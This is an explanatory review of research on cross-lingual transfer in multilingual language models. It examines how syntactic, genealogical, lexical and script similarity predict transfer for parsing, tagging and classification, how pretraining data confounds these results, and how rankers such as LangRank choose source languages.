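For tagging and parsing, Blaschke and colleagues tested 124 existing models from UDPipe 2, a toolkit for grammatical analysis. Each model was trained on a single treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, from Universal Dependencies. The models covered 70 source languages from 12 families and were tested on 153 target languages from 28 families, so many targets had no relative among the sources. Transfer was mostly poor. Tagging accuracy averaged 43.0% across languages, compared with 93.4% within a language. The labelled attachment score, which measures parsing, averaged 20.6% across languages, compared with 78.4% within a language.

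For topic classification, they used SIB-200, which has the same sentences in 194 languages (701 for training and 204 for testing), each labelled with one of seven topics. Because the sentences are translations of each other, the training sets for all source languages match in subject matter and amount of data, whereas treebanks vary in both. For each source language, they trained a small classifier on three kinds of input: counts of sequences of one to four characters (n-grams), the same counts after converting the text to Latin letters, and representations from mBERT.

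Seven of the ten measures compare languages: syntactic similarity from lang2vec, similarity of Grambank features, phonological similarity, similarity of sound inventories, lexical similarity, genealogical similarity and geographic proximity. The other three, which describe the datasets, are character overlap, the overlap of longer units (words, trigrams or subword tokens, depending on the experiment) and the size of the training set. The correlations below are calculated within each target, then averaged over the targets.

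| Experiment | Main average correlations |
|---|---|
| Parsing | Syntactic 0.57, Grambank 0.42, word overlap 0.34 |
| Tagging | Syntactic 0.37, word overlap 0.33 |
| Topics from n-grams | Trigram overlap 0.65, character overlap 0.49, lexical 0.49 |
| Topics from n-grams in Latin letters | Lexical 0.61, trigram overlap 0.55, genealogical 0.55 |
| Topics from mBERT representations | Character overlap 0.27, Grambank 0.26, genealogical 0.25 |

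The size of the training set had almost no correlation with parsing or tagging scores, and the two measures of sound were generally weak.

### Why the pattern follows the input

The n-gram classifier's only input is counts of short strings, which carry almost no information about word order. If it learns from Danish sentences that *fisk* goes with a certain topic, it can recognise the topic in a Faroese sentence containing *fiskur*. As expected, trigram overlap predicts its results best.

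Converting the text to Latin letters changes how well some measures correlate with transfer. In the original scripts, transfer is poor between languages that share few characters, so character overlap has a correlation of 0.49. After conversion, all the languages use the same letters, and the correlation drops to 0.11. The correlation for lexical similarity rises from 0.49 to 0.61, probably because words that sound alike now look alike too.

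A parser has to find the word on which each word depends. A parser trained on a language where the object follows the verb will tend to look for the verb on the wrong side of the object in a language where the object comes first. A word's tag depends more on the word itself. This would explain why syntactic similarity correlates less strongly with transfer in tagging than in parsing, while word overlap correlates about equally with both.

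The mBERT classifier starts from representations that are already shared across many languages. Its average accuracy across languages was 42.6%, about twice that of the n-gram classifiers, and no measure had a correlation above 0.27 with its results. Its accuracy depended more on which languages were in mBERT's pretraining data. It averaged 68.3% when that data included both source and target, 46.5% with only the target, 36.1% with only the source, and 33.2% with neither.

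The best measure also depends on whether the target language was in mBERT's pretraining data. For targets that were, Grambank (0.32) and syntactic similarity (0.31) have the highest correlations with transfer, while subword overlap correlates at only 0.03. For the other targets, character overlap (0.38) and subword overlap (0.34) have the highest correlations, possibly because mBERT relies mostly on fragments that it learned from other languages.

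Transfer scores depend heavily on the model's input. The n-gram and mBERT classifiers do the same task on the same sentences, but their results have a correlation of only 0.28. The mBERT classifier's results have a correlation of 0.64 with those of the UDPipe taggers, which do a different task but also use mBERT representations. Some of this agreement comes from the target languages, since both do better on languages mBERT was pretrained on.

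### Correlations with grammar that a model cannot use

The full results for topic classification provide a useful check on what a correlation with grammar means.

| Measure | N-grams | N-grams in Latin letters | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram or subword overlap | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Character overlap | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Lexical | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Genealogical | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
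| Grambank | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Sound inventory | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Syntactic | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Closeness on the map | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Phonological | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Syntactic similarity correlates with the results of classifiers that can't detect syntax (0.29 and 0.36), and Grambank similarity correlates even more strongly. These correlations must be indirect. They probably arise because languages with similar grammar also tend to share ancestors and vocabulary. Blaschke and colleagues explain the figures for sound inventories similarly, saying that languages with similar inventories tend to have more strings in common.

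The correlation of 0.37 between syntactic similarity and tagging is hardly higher than these indirect ones, so by itself it is weak evidence that similar grammar helps a tagger. The mixed-effects models are more informative because they include all the measures together. When syntactic similarity rises from 0 to 1 and everything else stays the same, the predicted score rises by 53 points for parsing and 21 for tagging, but by practically nothing for either n-gram classifier. We would expect this if grammar matters for both grammatical tasks, and more for parsing. The result for tagging is less certain, because sound inventories also have a significant effect in the same model, and a tagger that reads text has no obvious way to use them.

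### How the averages were calculated

Blaschke and colleagues counted non-significant correlations as 0, which lowers weak averages much more than strong ones and so exaggerates the gap between weak and strong measures. If the true correlation were 0.20 for every target, most of the measured correlations, each computed over 70 sources, would fall below the 0.24 needed for significance, and the average would be about 0.12. If the true correlation were 0.57, almost all of them would be significant and the average would hardly change.

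The effect also differs between tasks. Topic classification has 194 sources, so the threshold is only 0.14, and a true correlation of 0.20 would give an average of about 0.18. This means low averages for parsing and topic classification are not strictly comparable.

An average also hides large differences between target languages. The correlation between syntactic similarity and parsing scores is 0.81 for Albanian and for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India. It counts as 0 for Amharic and is −0.60 for Karo, a language of Brazil. Faroese has no value because lang2vec has too little syntactic data on it.

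More seriously, the averages appear to include the target language as one of its own sources. Korean is the only member of its family among the 194 languages in the topic experiments, so every other language has a genealogical similarity of 0 to it. If Korean itself were not among the sources, all the similarities would be 0 and no correlation could be calculated. But the paper reports a correlation of 0.53 between genealogical similarity and the n-gram classifier's results for Korean, which is higher than the average of 0.45 for all targets. Including Korean as one of the 194 sources is enough to produce this correlation.

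This probably inflates the averages for topic classification most, since every target there has its own training data. The n-gram classifiers should be affected more than the mBERT classifier because they gain much more from training in the target language. They average 66.7% within a language and 20.1% across languages, compared with 58.2% and 42.6% for mBERT. Part of the difference between 0.65 and 0.27 may therefore be unrelated to transfer.

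For parsing, at most 70 of the 153 targets can have a source in the same language. The correlation with syntactic similarity doesn't depend on these targets, because it is also high for languages with no training treebank in the study, such as Albanian, Bhojpuri and Breton (0.76).

### Points lost by following each measure

Blaschke and colleagues also calculated the selection loss of each measure, meaning how far the most similar source scores below the best one. The target language can't have been a candidate here, because it would always have been the most similar and the losses would have been close to 0. These are the average losses in percentage points from Blaschke and colleagues' summary of the study:

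| Measure used to choose the source | Parsing | Tagging | Topics, n-grams | Topics, mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 7 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Genealogical | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Lexical | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Grambank | 10 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Word, trigram or subword overlap | 11 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Closeness on the map | 13 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Sound inventory | 13 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| Phonological | 13 | 15 | 17 | 12 |
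| Character overlap | 16 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Largest training set | 21 | 29 | – | – |

Choosing the largest training set is by far the worst rule, partly because it selects the same source for nearly every target. Trigram overlap is clearly the best guide for the n-gram classifier, so its high correlation isn't due only to same-language sources.

For parsing, genealogical and lexical similarity lose only a point more than syntactic similarity, and for tagging, genealogical similarity does slightly better. Measures with different correlations can still pick the same source, because a correlation depends on all the sources and not only the best one. Suppose a target has one closely related source that scores 50 and four unrelated sources that score 40, 30, 20 and 10. If syntactic similarity falls in equal steps from the first source to the last, its correlation with the scores is 1. Genealogical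 similarity is 0 for all four unrelated sources, so its correlation is only 0.71, but both measures pick the best source.

Blaschke and colleagues found that closely related languages always have similar syntax, while unrelated languages may or may not. Syntactic similarity correlates more strongly with transfer than relatedness does, partly because it can rank distant source languages, which a developer would not use if a close relative were available. When the target has no relatives among the sources, relatedness can't help rank them, and syntactic similarity should have a real advantage.

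Differences of a point or two between measures mean little. The parsing losses for syntactic similarity have a standard deviation of 10 points, so some targets lose nothing and others lose far more than 7. Each measure was also judged only on the languages for which it could be calculated, so the syntactic figures exclude Faroese. On de Vries and colleagues' tagging results for XLM-R, the same procedure gave the smallest loss for Grambank (5 points), followed by lexical similarity (6) and syntactic similarity (7).

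Testing several candidate source languages helps more than finding the perfect measure. If a developer trains parsers on the three most syntactically similar languages instead of only the top one, and keeps the best parser, the average loss falls from 7 points to 3. With the three most closely related languages, it falls from 8 to 4. With the three languages that have the largest training sets, it is still 18.

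Results from another task can also guide the choice of source language. Choosing the source that worked best for tagging loses only 1 point in parsing, but this case is unusually easy because the same UDPipe networks produce both the tags and the parses. Choosing by the results of de Vries and colleagues' XLM-R taggers loses 7 points in parsing, the same as choosing by syntactic similarity. For the mBERT topic classifier, choosing by the UDPipe tagging results loses 4 points, half as much as choosing by the best similarity measure. But choosing a source for parsing by the mBERT classifier's results loses 18 points, probably because that classifier does about equally well with many of the languages mBERT was pretrained on, whether or not they resemble the target.

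### Evidence from smaller studies

Samardžić and colleagues (2022) tested parsers in 47 source and 62 target languages and, according to Blaschke and colleagues, also found syntactic similarity to be important. Lauscher and colleagues (2020) tested mBERT and XLM-R on five tasks and, according to Philippy and colleagues, found that syntactic similarity was related to transfer for parsing, natural language inference and question answering. English was the only source language, so the study can't show that a source more similar to the target would do better.

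Muller, Gupta and colleagues, in *Languages You Know Influence Those You Learn* (2023), used several sources. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model from Google that gives its answers as text, on question answering, entity recognition and natural language inference, with up to 90 language pairs. Their lexical measure compares how often each sequence of three characters occurs in the two datasets, so it is closer to trigram overlap than to a comparison of word lists. The Pearson correlations were as follows:

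| Task | Syntactic | Phonological | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Named entity recognition | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Natural language inference | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

These correlations pool all the targets, but they are less exposed to target effects than most pooled correlations, because Muller and colleagues measured transfer as the model's score in the target language minus its score in the source language. If Finnish is a hard language to be tested in, the result for English to Finnish is lower, but the result for Finnish to English is higher because the Finnish score is subtracted. Both directions have the same similarity, so the two effects cancel, but they still add scatter, which lowers the correlations.

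Muller and colleagues conclude that similarity of syntax, word formation and sounds predicts transfer much better than lexical similarity. Their correlations support this for syntax and sounds in question answering, though that result comes from only seven languages. In entity recognition, lexical similarity correlates with transfer more strongly than syntax or sounds do, and in inference none of the three correlates with transfer. A regression that combined several measures with how well mT5 had learned the target language picked the best source language 64% of the time for question answering, 50% for entity recognition and 16% for inference.

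### Similarity of documents instead of languages

For some tasks, the relevant similarity may be between documents rather than languages. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, an October 2026 study of sentence roles in abstracts, compares linguistic proximity with a combined measure of how similarly abstracts in two languages are organised. The researchers took the five roles (background, objective, method, result and conclusion) from the section headings in published abstracts, then removed the headings.

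Over the 72 transfer pairs, document structure correlated at 0.37 with the scores of an mBERT model and at 0.31 to 0.34 with those of three small generative models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Linguistic proximity correlated significantly with scores only for Gemma, and that result was not significant when measured with Spearman correlation. For Qwen, the correlation with proximity was −0.04.

Chinese and Russian show how the two kinds of similarity can diverge. The Russian abstracts contain no background sentences, and the Chinese ones contain four out of 24,649. Both usually start with the objective. The languages are unrelated, but their document structures have a similarity of 0.89, and Qwen scored 0.605 on Russian after training on Chinese, compared with an average of 0.525 for all transfer pairs. (The score is F1 averaged over the five roles.)

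The most consistent single component was how often each role occurs. Its correlation with transfer was between 0.29 and 0.43, and it remained significant for three of the four models after controlling for each source model's performance in its own language. This is plausibly because a model that has hardly ever seen a background sentence is unlikely to predict one, and since the score weights every role equally, missing one role completely can lower the score by up to a fifth. The generative models saw each sentence in isolation, so they couldn't have used the order of the sections.

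But the mechanism doesn't explain every pair. Qwen trained on Chinese scored 0.655 on Indonesian, one of its best transfer scores, although Indonesian abstracts typically begin with background. Qwen also scored 0.642 from Japanese to Chinese but 0.451 from Chinese to Japanese, a difference that no symmetric measure can predict.

The study's evidence that document structure matters is stronger than its evidence that linguistic similarity doesn't. Its measure of linguistic proximity combines syntax, sounds, geography and family membership, so the combined score could hide a useful signal from one of them. The abstracts for each language also come from a single database, and the databases differ in their mix of subjects. The document structures may therefore reflect the habits of particular journals more than those of a language community. Comparing document structures also requires labelled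 abstracts in the target language, which a developer who needs zero-shot transfer is unlikely to have.

### Testing the explanations for conflicting results

Philippy and colleagues' 2023 review lists several conflicting findings. Lin and colleagues (2019) and Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) found that vocabulary overlap mattered more for tasks such as tagging and entity recognition than for inference, while Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found the opposite. Five studies linked genealogical closeness to better transfer, but Ahuja and colleagues' regression left it out. Studies that changed the word order of artificial languages agreed that word order matters but disagreed on how much. Blaschke and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found syntactic similarity relatively unimportant for both tagging and parsing.

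Philippy and colleagues suggest that studies disagree about vocabulary overlap because they used different statistical models. Lin and Srinivasan used decision trees, which can capture nonlinear relationships, while Ahuja used lasso, a form of linear regression. If a little overlap helps a great deal and more adds hardly anything, a linear model could underrate overlap.

Ahuja and colleagues used English as their only source language, while Srinivasan and colleagues used between 15 and 40. With one source language, a regression can't separate the effect of overlap with English from everything else that makes a target language easy or hard. The choice of lasso may better explain why the genealogical measure is missing. Lasso often keeps one of several strongly correlated predictors and drops the others. Genealogical and lexical similarity are correlated in this way, so lasso could drop either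 of them even if both are related to transfer.

How strongly a similarity measure correlates with transfer depends on the task. In Blaschke and colleagues' study, the correlation between syntactic similarity and transfer was 0.37 for tagging and 0.57 for parsing, even though both tasks used the same networks, sentences and languages. Averaging over tasks, or generalising from one of them, hides this difference.

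The choice of languages also matters, though its effect appears smaller. When Blaschke and colleagues kept only the target languages that were in mBERT's pretraining data, the correlation of syntactic similarity with parsing rose from 0.57 to 0.69, and with tagging from 0.37 to 0.46. Some of this increase may be artificial, because languages in the pretraining data are also more likely to have a training treebank, and so a same-language source. Even if the whole increase is real, a change of about 0.1 can reorder two measures with similar correlations but can't make a strong predictor useless.

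A narrow range of similarity can do more damage. If a study's languages have only a fraction *u* of the original spread in similarity, and the relation is otherwise the same, a correlation of *r* becomes

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.57 to 0.33, so two studies could report these different values for the same underlying relation because one covered a more uniform group of languages. Eronen and colleagues' parsing correlation fell by a similar amount, from 0.74 to 0.49, without Japanese and Korean.

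The range of differences tested also explains much of the disagreement about word order. According to Philippy and colleagues, reversing or randomly scrambling the words harmed transfer much more than rearranging them to match the order of another real language. No two natural languages differ as much in word order as a language and its scrambled version, so experiments with scrambled text show that word order can matter but overestimate its effect between real languages.

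None of this fully explains Lin and colleagues' result on syntax. Blaschke and colleagues suspect that the choice of languages is responsible, but also point out that Lin and colleagues added training data in the target language where they could. A parser that has seen even a few sentences of the target language can learn its word order directly, so it has less to gain from a source language with similar grammar. The result may therefore not apply to zero-shot transfer.

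Studies of grammatical similarity disagree most about natural language inference. K and colleagues, Lauscher and colleagues, and Ahuja and colleagues all found an effect of syntax or word order. Srinivasan and colleagues found that language similarity had little importance for inference, and Muller and colleagues found no correlation with syntax. Differences in study design account for the split. K and colleagues scrambled the words, and the other two studies that found an effect used only English as the source. The two that compared several natural source languages found little or no effect. Languages that differ most from English in syntax often have less pretraining text, so results from English alone could reflect how well the model learned the target language. There is therefore little evidence that choosing a source language with similar grammar improves transfer on inference.

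## Separating similarity from pretraining data and script

Most languages with plenty of text and annotated data are European. German, Spanish and Danish, for example, are related to English, share its alphabet, make up much of a model's pretraining data and have carefully checked test sets. A distant language often lacks all of these advantages. If a model trained on English does better in German than in Telugu, the cause could be grammar or script, but it could also be the amount of pretraining data. German Wikipedia has more than eleven times as many characters as Telugu Wikipedia, according to *A Balanced Data Approach for Evaluating Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Malkin, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2022). Pretraining data and script are confounds. They are related to both similarity and transfer, so they can produce a correlation between the two.

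Comparing source languages for a single target language holds the target's pretraining data constant. The sources can still differ in how well the model handles them and in whether they share the target's script.

### Pretraining and similarity in one regression

The clearest early measurement comes from the tagging study by de Vries and colleagues. XLM-R's pretraining data included 53 of their 65 source languages and 58 of their 105 targets, so they could estimate the effect of pretraining alongside that of similarity. They fitted a mixed-effects model to the whole matrix, with these results:

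| Factor | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Target in the pretraining data | +19.2 |
| Source in the pretraining data | +5.6 |
| Both in the pretraining data (additional) | +7.4 |
| LDND, from the most similar pair to the least similar | −12.7 |
| Same language family | +6.8 |
| Same type of writing system, such as two alphabets | +3.6 |
| Same writing system | +1.4 |
| Same order of subject, object and verb | +1.3 |

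The starting point is 42.2%, the prediction for a pair with the smallest LDND and none of the other factors. Take Faroese, which is not in XLM-R's pretraining data, with Icelandic as the source. If Icelandic is 0.3 of the way along the LDND scale (an assumed value), the predicted accuracy is

42.2 + 5.6 + 6.8 + 3.6 + 1.4 + 1.3 − 0.3 × 12.7 = 57.1

Finnish belongs to another family but has the same alphabet and basic word order. Japanese has neither. With both at the far end of the LDND scale, the predictions are:

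| Source | Faroese as it is | If Faroese had been in the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 57.1 | 83.7 |
| Finnish | 41.4 | 68.0 |
| Japanese | 35.1 | 61.7 |

Replacing Finnish with Icelandic as the source language raises the score by 15.7 points. Adding Faroese to the pretraining data raises it by 26.6 points with any of the three sources. With that addition, even Japanese scores higher than Icelandic does in the first column.

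But the prediction of 57.1% is much too low. The Faroese tagger that Vandenbulcke and colleagues trained on Icelandic and Danish reached 78.2%, which is closer to the second column. A likely reason is that XLM-R was pretrained on Icelandic, which is close enough to written Faroese to help. De Vries and colleagues noticed the same thing about Faroese, Old East Slavic and Western Armenian, each of which is mutually intelligible in writing with a pretraining language. Of the twelve unseen source languages, only these three ranked above the bottom quarter of sources. Counting only these three as pretrained raised the share of variance explained by the measured factors from 47.1% to 54.6%.

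Transfer depends on the target's similarity both to the source language and to the languages in the pretraining data. Choosing a different source changes only the similarity to the source. A study that correlates that similarity with transfer may partly be measuring the effect of similarity to the pretraining languages, since a target close to a well-resourced source is also close to a language in the pretraining data.

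The 6.8-point coefficient for language family is weak evidence of how much a shared family helps in, say, Uralic or Turkic, because about 97% of the same-family pairs are Indo-European. Indo-European languages make up 45 of the 65 sources and 56 of the targets. Part of the benefit may also come from the amount of pretraining text, because the regression records only whether a language was included in the pretraining data, and so treats Welsh and German alike.

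### The variance left for similarity

Two figures summarise how well the regression fits. With *F* for the variance due to the measured factors, *R* for the variance due to the random adjustments and *E* for the remaining error:

marginal R² = F / (F + R + E)

conditional R² = (F + R) / (F + R + E)

The marginal figure is 47.1% and the conditional figure is 91.1%. The 44-point difference comes from the adjustments for individual sources, targets and target families, which describe how easy or hard a language is without explaining why. The variance between targets was more than three times the variance between sources, so sources account for less than 11 of the 44 points.

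Much of the 47.1% also comes from whether the target was in the pretraining data. Averaged over the sources, 82% of which were in that data, including the target adds 25.2 points. With 58 of 105 targets included, this difference produces a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, compared with 22.4 for all the transfer scores. The square of 12.5/22.4 is 0.31, so by this rough calculation, the target's inclusion accounts for about 31% of the variance, or two thirds of what all the measured factors account for together.

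This limits how well any similarity measure can forecast scores. Romanian was the best source, with an average accuracy of 67.2%, while English came 19th with 62.4%. That 4.8-point gap is small compared with the gap between targets in the pretraining data, where Romanian reached 81.5%, and the other targets, where it reached 49.8%. But averages over all targets understate the value of choosing a source for a particular one, as the Faroese example shows. A measure that explains little of the variation in scores across all language pairs can still help a developer gain 15 points on one target.

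### Equalising the task data

One way to control for pretraining is to exclude languages missing from the model's pretraining data. Martínez-García, Badia and Barnes (2021) did this in *Evaluating morphological typology in zero-shot cross-lingual transfer*. They divided 19 languages into four types by how they build words. These include isolating languages like Vietnamese, which tend to have one unit of meaning per word, and agglutinative ones like Turkish, which attach strings of separable endings. They then measured how many points mBERT and XLM-R lost between the source language and the target.

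In tagging, scores fell by an additional 25.9 points when the target language was outside the pretraining data, and by 8.6 points when it was a different type of language from the source. The researchers then removed Cantonese, Algerian and Maltese, which the models had not been pretrained on. The effect of type remained significant, so it was not caused by missing pretraining data. However, it was weak, accounting for about 6% of the variance in the original data. For sentiment analysis, they found large effects of pretraining but no significant effect of type, with or without the three languages.

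Training sets also need to be the same size, because a larger one can make transfer worse. When Martínez-García and colleagues increased the German tagging data from 80,000 to 150,000 examples, XLM-R's accuracy fell by 25.4 points on languages of the same type as German and by 19.5 on the others. A study that used every available sentence could therefore make a source with plenty of data look worst on the target languages most like it. De Vries and colleagues gave every source 10,000 training examples, sampling from large treebanks and repeating the sentences in small ones. This equalises the amount of training but not its variety. Marathi, Hebrew and Tamil were poor sources, perhaps only because they had fewer than 200 distinct sentences each.

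Parallel test sets contain translations of the same sentences, which removes differences in subject matter. But they can't correct for unequal pretraining, as mBERT's topic classification results in the study by Blaschke and colleagues showed.

### Changing the script

In the tagging regression, sharing a writing system and its type adds only 5 points. But several scripts in the data are used by only one language or family, so the regression can't fully separate the effect of script from that of language family. Thai, for example, is the only language in the data that uses its script and the only one from its family.

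Serbian and Sanskrit are a more informative comparison, because both have task data in Latin letters but XLM-R was pretrained on them in other scripts. Sanskrit never became a good source, but Serbian did, probably because XLM-R was also pretrained on Croatian, which is nearly the same language in Latin letters. Transfer seems to depend on whether the model has learned words in the script of the task data.

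Transliteration changes a text's script without changing its language. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* describes 16 models, each pretrained on eight languages. The researchers varied whether those languages were similar and whether they shared a script, and used each group's text in four forms: ordinary spelling, phonetic symbols, Latin letters and a cipher. The cipher shifts every Latin letter by a number of places that differs between languages, so the languages share an alphabet but hardly any meaningful words. In one language, a shift of four places turns *apple* into *ettpi*.

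In tagging, for languages absent from pretraining, the cipher gave at least 90% of the improvement that plain Latin letters gave in all four groups. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding characters that were missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary and would have been replaced with an "unknown" symbol. In entity recognition, the cipher's share of the improvement ranged from 12% in one group to more than 100% in another, so shared words sometimes mattered much more. All these models were trained on the target language, so the experiment measures how well they adapt to a new language, not zero-shot transfer.

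*One Form to Transfer Them All* pretrained models on English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam, using either ordinary spelling or Latin letters throughout. The tokenizers start from bytes, so they have no unknown characters. The researchers then tested zero-shot transfer to four new languages on classifying the purpose of a user's request. The table gives F1 for the largest models.

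| Target | Script in the pretraining data | Close relative in the pretraining data | Ordinary spelling | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | No | Hindi, Urdu | 3.6 | 31.2 |
| Greek | No | None | 11.6 | 19.3 |
| French | Yes | Spanish | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Arabic | Yes | None | 15.7 | 13.3 |

Bengali gained by far the most at all three model sizes. It is the only one of the four languages with close relatives in the pretraining data but a script of its own, which suggests that a difference in script can prevent the model from using similarity between languages. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only one language represents each combination of relatedness and script. French also gained 8 points without needing a new script, so some of the improvement must have another cause.

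To test the effect of script fairly, text has to be transliterated before pretraining. When the researchers took the largest model pretrained on ordinary spelling and fine-tuned it on text in Latin letters, its average on the eight pretraining languages fell from 82.9 to 64.0. That drop reflects the loss of what the model had learned in the original scripts, so it isn't evidence of how similar the languages are.

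Script remains a barrier in current reasoning models, at least for factual recall, but it may be fairly easy to lower. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* reports that the gap between scripts shrank significantly when the researchers taught a model to consider different ways of transliterating a name.

### Pretraining on chosen languages

The most direct way to remove the confound is to pretrain new models on equal amounts of text in each language, though "equal" can mean several things. Shani and colleagues point out that the same number of bytes holds less content in scripts that need more bytes per character, and the same number of tokens holds less in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. They conclude from their survey that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers correct for such differences.

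Malkin and colleagues pretrained a small BERT model on every pair of 22 languages, using 10 million characters of Wikipedia text for each language. They measured how much better or worse each model predicted hidden words in one language than a model trained on that language alone. Sharing a script had a significant effect, but sharing a language family did not. Pairs with different scripts produced both the largest gains and more of the losses.

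The result for family is weaker evidence against similarity than it looks, because the category is so broad. Twelve of the 22 languages are Indo-European, and they make up 66 of the 70 same-family pairs. Irish and Nepali count as relatives, just as Swedish and German do. The study shows that belonging to the same huge family isn't enough, but it leaves open whether closer relatives help. It also found that the benefit was often one-sided, which no symmetric measure of similarity can predict. For example, adding Finnish improved the model's German, but adding German made its Finnish worse.

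A much larger experiment with a finer measure produced a different result. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) pretrained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. They added text from ten similar or ten dissimilar languages to a fixed amount of text in the target language, and expressed the effect as an equivalent change in the amount of target-language text. For languages with little text, a moderate addition helped as much as increasing their own text by up to 33%. The benefit depended mainly on how similar the added languages' syntax was to the target's, and vocabulary overlap contributed little more. For languages with plenty of text, performance fell, in some cases by as much as if over 85% of their text had been removed.

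These two studies mostly measured how well a model predicts text. Kallini and colleagues tested something closer to zero-shot transfer on a task. They pretrained on translated sentence pairs, which roughly equalised content and quantity, and their inference test sets were parallel too. Even with all shared tokens in place, accuracy was 26 points higher in Spanish than in Swahili. Unequal pretraining text can't easily explain such a large gap, and script can't either, since Turkish and Swahili use Latin letters but scored lower than Chinese and Arabic. However, English was the only source language, and the study doesn't show how well each model would have done after training in the target language. Some of the gap may also come from the XLM-R tokenizer they used, which was built on unequal data.

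Two further studies looked at grammar. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, used structural priming, in which a passive sentence becomes more probable after another passive. If this happens when the two sentences are in different languages, the model must represent the construction partly in common. Earlier work had found weaker priming between English and Polish or Greek than between English and Dutch or Spanish, but those models had also been trained on less Polish and Greek text. Arnett and colleagues trained small models with the same amount of text available in every language.

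When training continued on the first language alongside the second, priming into English appeared with all four languages. When training switched completely from one language to the other, every Dutch and Spanish model still showed priming at the end, but only one of the Polish and Greek models did. Unequal data therefore did not cause the whole difference. The evidence for similarity is thin, because it rests on four languages and the test sentences differed between them.

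Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, extended this approach to 15 first languages, with English always second. They collected 64 million sentences per language, discarding sentences that mixed languages, about 48 million in Indonesian alone, because stray English in the first-language data would help transfer. They trained each model for 64,000 steps, introducing English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps. They then tested whether each model preferred a grammatical English sentence to an ungrammatical one, and counted the sentences it got wrong that a model trained only on English got right.

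First languages whose syntax differed more from that of English did more harm. The rank correlation between syntactic distance and harm was 0.37 when both languages were present from the start, which is not significant with 15 languages, and 0.74 when English was added last. The slope also more than doubled, so the increase is probably real, although two correlations based on 15 languages could differ this much by chance.

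Script may account for some of the correlation. Five of the six languages furthest from English use a non-Latin script, compared with two of the nine closest. When Issam and colleagues retrained the models for these seven languages on text in Latin letters, the first language helped English grammar more in a priming test. The distances come from URIEL's table, with gaps filled from related and neighbouring languages, so they also reflect ancestry and geography.

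In most of these experiments, similarity still has an effect when the amount of data is equal, though few of them tested zero-shot transfer on a task. The effect appears strongest when the model was trained on little text in the target language and much more in another, as is usual for low-resource languages. Chang and colleagues found that similar languages helped in this situation, and Issam and colleagues found the clearest effect of language distance when English had the least training time.

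## Combining measures in a model that ranks source languages

Similarity measures often rank source languages differently. The target's closest relative may have very little training data, and a measure that works well for parsing may work badly for classifying topics. Lin and colleagues trained a model, LangRank, to combine the measures. It learns from past transfer experiments how much each measure matters for a task, then ranks the candidate source languages for a new target.

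### How LangRank works

Lin and colleagues built a separate ranker for each task in four steps:

1. They filled a transfer matrix for the task. For parsing, 30 languages gave 870 pairs.
2. They described each pair with a list of features. Some describe the datasets: the sizes of the two training sets, the overlap of their words, and their type-token ratios (distinct words divided by running words, which tends to be higher in languages with many word forms). The others are six distances from URIEL: genealogical, geographic, syntactic, phonological, inventory and featural.
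3. They trained a set of decision trees to put the sources for each target in the right order.
4. They tested the ranker on a language it had not seen. For each language in turn, they removed all its pairs from the training data, trained a new ranker on the rest, and had it rank the other languages as sources.

A decision tree scores each pair using a series of yes/no questions. In a small tree that Lin and colleagues show for translation from Galician, any source with a genealogical distance below 0.4 gets a high score, whatever the size of its dataset. LangRank adds up the scores from 100 trees. Its training procedure, gradient boosting, builds the trees one after another, with each new tree correcting mistakes left by the earlier ones.

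LambdaRank trains the model by comparing pairs of source languages for the same target language. If two sources are ranked wrongly, it adjusts their scores toward the right order. The adjustment is larger when swapping the two would improve the ranking more, which is usually the case near the top. Because LambdaRank never compares sources for different targets, how easy or difficult a target is doesn't distort the ranking.

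Building the matrix, the first step, takes nearly all the work. After that, ranking the sources for a new target requires only the features, and the URIEL distances are available even before anyone has collected text in that language. *DonorRank* (2026) uses the same approach for speech recognition and compares it with always choosing the closest relative.

### Scoring a ranking with NDCG

Lin and colleagues judged the rankings by normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which comes from research on search engines. Each source first gets a relevance γ according to its true rank. The best source has the highest relevance, the next best has one less, and so on down to 0. The discounted cumulative gain (DCG) then adds up the value of the sources in the predicted order, counting each one less the further down it appears:

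DCG = Σ (2^γᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

Here *i* is the position in the predicted ranking and γᵢ is the relevance of the source language at that position. NDCG is this sum divided by the same sum for the perfect ranking.

For example, Pires and colleagues report tagging scores on Italian of 93.7 with transfer from Spanish, 91.6 from English and 88.4 from German. With relevances of 3, 2 and 1, these sources have gains of 7, 3 and 1. The discounts for the three positions in the ranking are 1, 1.585 and 2.

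| Predicted order | DCG | NDCG | Points lost by using the top source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, English, German | 7 + 1.89 + 0.50 = 9.39 | 1 | 0 |
| Spanish, German, English | 7 + 0.63 + 1.50 = 9.13 | 0.97 | 0 |
| English, Spanish, German | 3 + 4.42 + 0.50 = 7.92 | 0.84 | 2.1 |
| German, English, Spanish | 1 + 1.89 + 3.50 = 6.39 | 0.68 | 5.3 |

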